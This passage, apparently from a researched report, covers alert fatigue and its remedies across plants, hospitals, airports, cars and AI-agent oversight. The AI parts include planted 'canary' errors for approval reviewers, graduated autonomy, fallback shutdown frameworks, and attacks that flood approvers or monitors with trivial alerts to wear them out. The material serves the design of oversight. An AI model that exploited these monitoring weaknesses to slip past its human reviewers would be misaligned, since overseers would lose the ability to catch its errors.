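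Alarm standards barely cover whether alerts stay effective. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, notes that the measures of alarm performance have changed little since EEMUA 191, even though later standards have built on it. Most of these measures count alarms. EEMUA 191 also includes a questionnaire on which operators sort each alarm into one of five classes, from "action" to "nuisance". Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, tested whether operators agree when they use it. In a simulator, 13 qualified operators were given the same 28 alarms in the same order. All 13 classed one alarm as needing action, but their ratings of another ranged from "action" to "little use".

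Atkinson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.18 in this exercise and 0.20 in a second, while 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The statistic can understate agreement when most ratings fall into the same class, as many did here, but both values are far below that minimum. Atkinson also points out that safety analyses often assume, without evidence, that an operator will fail to deal with only one alarm in ten, and so count the plant as ten times safer for having the alarm.

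### Ranking alerts by severity

Another remedy is to keep the less important alerts but make them look different from those that signal danger. If the highest-ranked alerts are all serious and mostly true, people have a reason to respond to them even if they ignore the rest.

The most often cited study of ranking alerts by severity, by Paterno and colleagues (2009), compared two hospitals whose software warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations. One hospital ranked its warnings and the other showed them all in the same way. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that doctors accepted 100 per cent of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and 34 per cent at the second. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* also cites the study as evidence that ranking improves compliance.

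This trial measured how doctors responded, so it is more useful than most of the alarm counts, but an acceptance rate of exactly 100 per cent for the top rank of warnings is suspicious. Doctors make mistakes and have unusual patients, so some should have overridden a warning if they could. If the software refused to continue until the doctor dropped one of the drugs, even doctors who hadn't read the warning would be counted as accepting it. The figure may therefore reflect what the software allowed more than what doctors noticed. The trial also compared only two hospitals, which may have differed in their staff and patients, and it did not follow the same doctors to see whether their responses declined.

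Ranking alerts by priority works only if few of them get the top rank. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that most of the 2,040 alarms at the Milford Haven refinery had high priority, although many were only informative. Each engineer who adds an alarm has a reason to rank it highly, because nobody wants to have given a low rank to an alarm that turns out to matter. For hospital alerts, *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts consider ranking one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but that the literature has not settled how many levels there should be or what to call them.

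### Planted test items

Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The screener is supposed to stop the bag, and the software then reveals that the weapon was not real. The planted images make targets less rare and give the screener feedback. The software also records how many planted items each screener finds, which measures attention directly, unlike a count of alarms.

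In a laboratory experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback on every decision. This helped the volunteers keep finding targets when they became rare again. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last for someone who has screened bags for years.

Planting weapons takes many days to give a reliable measure of a screener's detection rate. If software plants weapons in 20 of the 1,000 bags that a screener sees in a day, and the screener finds 16, the detection rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. After 20 such days, the margin is about four points. A manager could therefore detect a gradual decline over months, but should not judge a screener on one day's results.

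Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who oversee AI agents, calling the planted errors canaries. They suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as often, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the work. These proposals have not been tested. In its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic planted one dangerous command per person, which measured attention but could not show whether regular planting would have improved it.

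Planting test items suits approval prompts because treating a planted request as real does no harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, adding 20 planted ones to every 1,000 would raise the share that should be refused from 0.1 to about 2 per cent. Planting suits bedside alarms much less well, because a fake cardiac arrest alarm would pull a nurse away from a patient who may need her. Planted items also have to resemble real ones closely, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes and keep missing the real errors.

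### Breaks and rotation

There is good evidence that breaks counter the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching the pointer with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. European aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuously viewing X-ray images, followed by a break of at least 10 minutes.

A ten-minute break should help less with habituation, since people in the five-day scanner experiment recovered from it only partly even overnight. It should not reduce distrust at all.

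Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers of AI agents have enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between working with an agent and doing the same work without one. This rotation also maintains the skills a reviewer needs to recognise mistakes. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with agents and a comparison group. Each rotation also creates a handover, and Citigroup's 284 alerts went to a desk that had taken over the job eight minutes before the order.

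### Filtering alerts and routing them by workload

A second detector can check an alert before it reaches anyone. In hospitals, a patient's movements can produce an electrical signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023) discusses software meant to recognise these false alarms. Tests on stored heart recordings can measure how many false and true alarms such software removes, but only a trial on a ward can show whether nurses then respond to true alarms sooner. The best-tested filter for AI agents so far is the classifier that replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts.

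Companies also propose showing reviewers fewer actions as an agent proves reliable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call this graduated autonomy in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, and cite Microsoft's view that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. The weakness is in how companies judge reliability. A company that relied on approval rates might relax its checks because reviewers were approving actions without reading them.

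*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the flow of alerts to how busy the person monitoring them is, whereas most filters treat that person's capacity as fixed. Its example is a submarine sailor who handles weapons and navigation contacts while also watching a security display for a network of nearly 1,000 computers and devices. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the vessel already records, so nobody would have to wear a sensor. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as a high load, and a deep, quiet transit as a low one.

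The system would separately estimate exposure to attack, which depends mainly on whether the vessel is communicating with the outside. During a routine communications window, load is low and exposure is high, so the sailor would see more alerts. When the crew is evading a torpedo and the vessel has no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so the system would hold back minor alerts. For each alert, it would choose whether to log it automatically, show the sailor the single riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass it to experts on shore if the vessel can reach them.

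The chemical plant experiments give the proposal some indirect support. Students who could check alarms mostly ignored the least accurate ones only if they also had a third task. But Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that such data predict how well a person reviews alerts, as a hypothesis. Their thresholds still need calibration, and no crew has used the system.

An attacker might also exploit the workload estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from it because an attacker could influence them, yet elsewhere they include the volume of alerts in their estimate of the sailor's capacity. Someone who set off hundreds of trivial alerts could make the sailor appear too busy to see the important one. The proposed safeguards are a log of everything the system handled by itself, and regular samples that the sailor has to review whatever the load. Bengio and colleagues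 cite work that anticipates similar attacks on approval prompts, designed to wear out the human approvers.

### When nobody answers

All of these remedies are meant to get a person to respond. Automatic fallback puts the system into a safe state when nobody does. After Milford Haven, the Health and Safety Executive recommended that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm" (quoted in Human Factors 101).

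United Nations Regulation 157 requires such a fallback for cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's constant attention. The car first signals the driver to take over. Within four seconds, it must intensify this request and add a signal that the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, takes about nine seconds and 160 metres. If the car keeps its speed during the ten-second wait, it travels a further 360 metres before it starts to brake.

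The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate movements of the head or body. If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning and turns it into a takeover request within 15 seconds. This check is harder to satisfy by habit than the steering-wheel sensor in the Autopilot study, where a small tug on the wheel could silence the alert.

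Fallback is the remedy least affected by repetition. Suppose monitors answer 60 per cent of alerts in time, and the fallback works in 95 per cent of the other cases. Only 2 per cent of dangerous events would go wrong, instead of 40 per cent. If years of repetition, or confidence in the fallback itself, halved the response rate to 30 per cent, failures would rise to 3.5 per cent. The car's approval tests can confirm that it stops as it should, but they are not required to measure how many drivers answer their hundredth request.

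Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. An airliner can't stop in flight, and a device that only measures a patient's heartbeat can't treat the patient. A car can stop, but doing so in a motorway lane is dangerous. For AI agents, an approval prompt has a fallback built in, because the action waits until someone answers. Agents that run without prompts need another fallback. Bengio and colleagues describe a framework from IBM that would first slow the agent down, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and finally shut it down. Google Cloud proposes grouping an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. Neither approach can recall an email that has already been sent.

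### What the rules require

Europe's certification rules for large aeroplanes contain the more detailed requirements for alerts. One of these rules, CS-25.1322, already applies to new designs. It requires that crews be able to detect and understand alerts easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. It ranks alerts as warnings, cautions and advisories by how quickly the crew must act. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, and the designer must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

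Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is much more general and covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bengio and colleagues quote it, the overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. It sets no limit on how often a system may alert them and no standard for how many errors they should catch.

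Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

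Neither provision explicitly requires evidence that alerts still work after long use. A manufacturer shows that an aircraft meets CS-25.1322 before it enters service. Separate rules require airline pilots to prove their skills in a simulator about twice a year. These checks test how pilots respond to alerts, but pilots expect something to go wrong during a test.

The AI Act could require more. Under Article 72, providers must collect data throughout a system's life to check whether it still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include effective human oversight. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a provider must find out whether overseers still catch errors after a year, for example by planting test items, but a provider could just as easily argue that a working stop button is enough.
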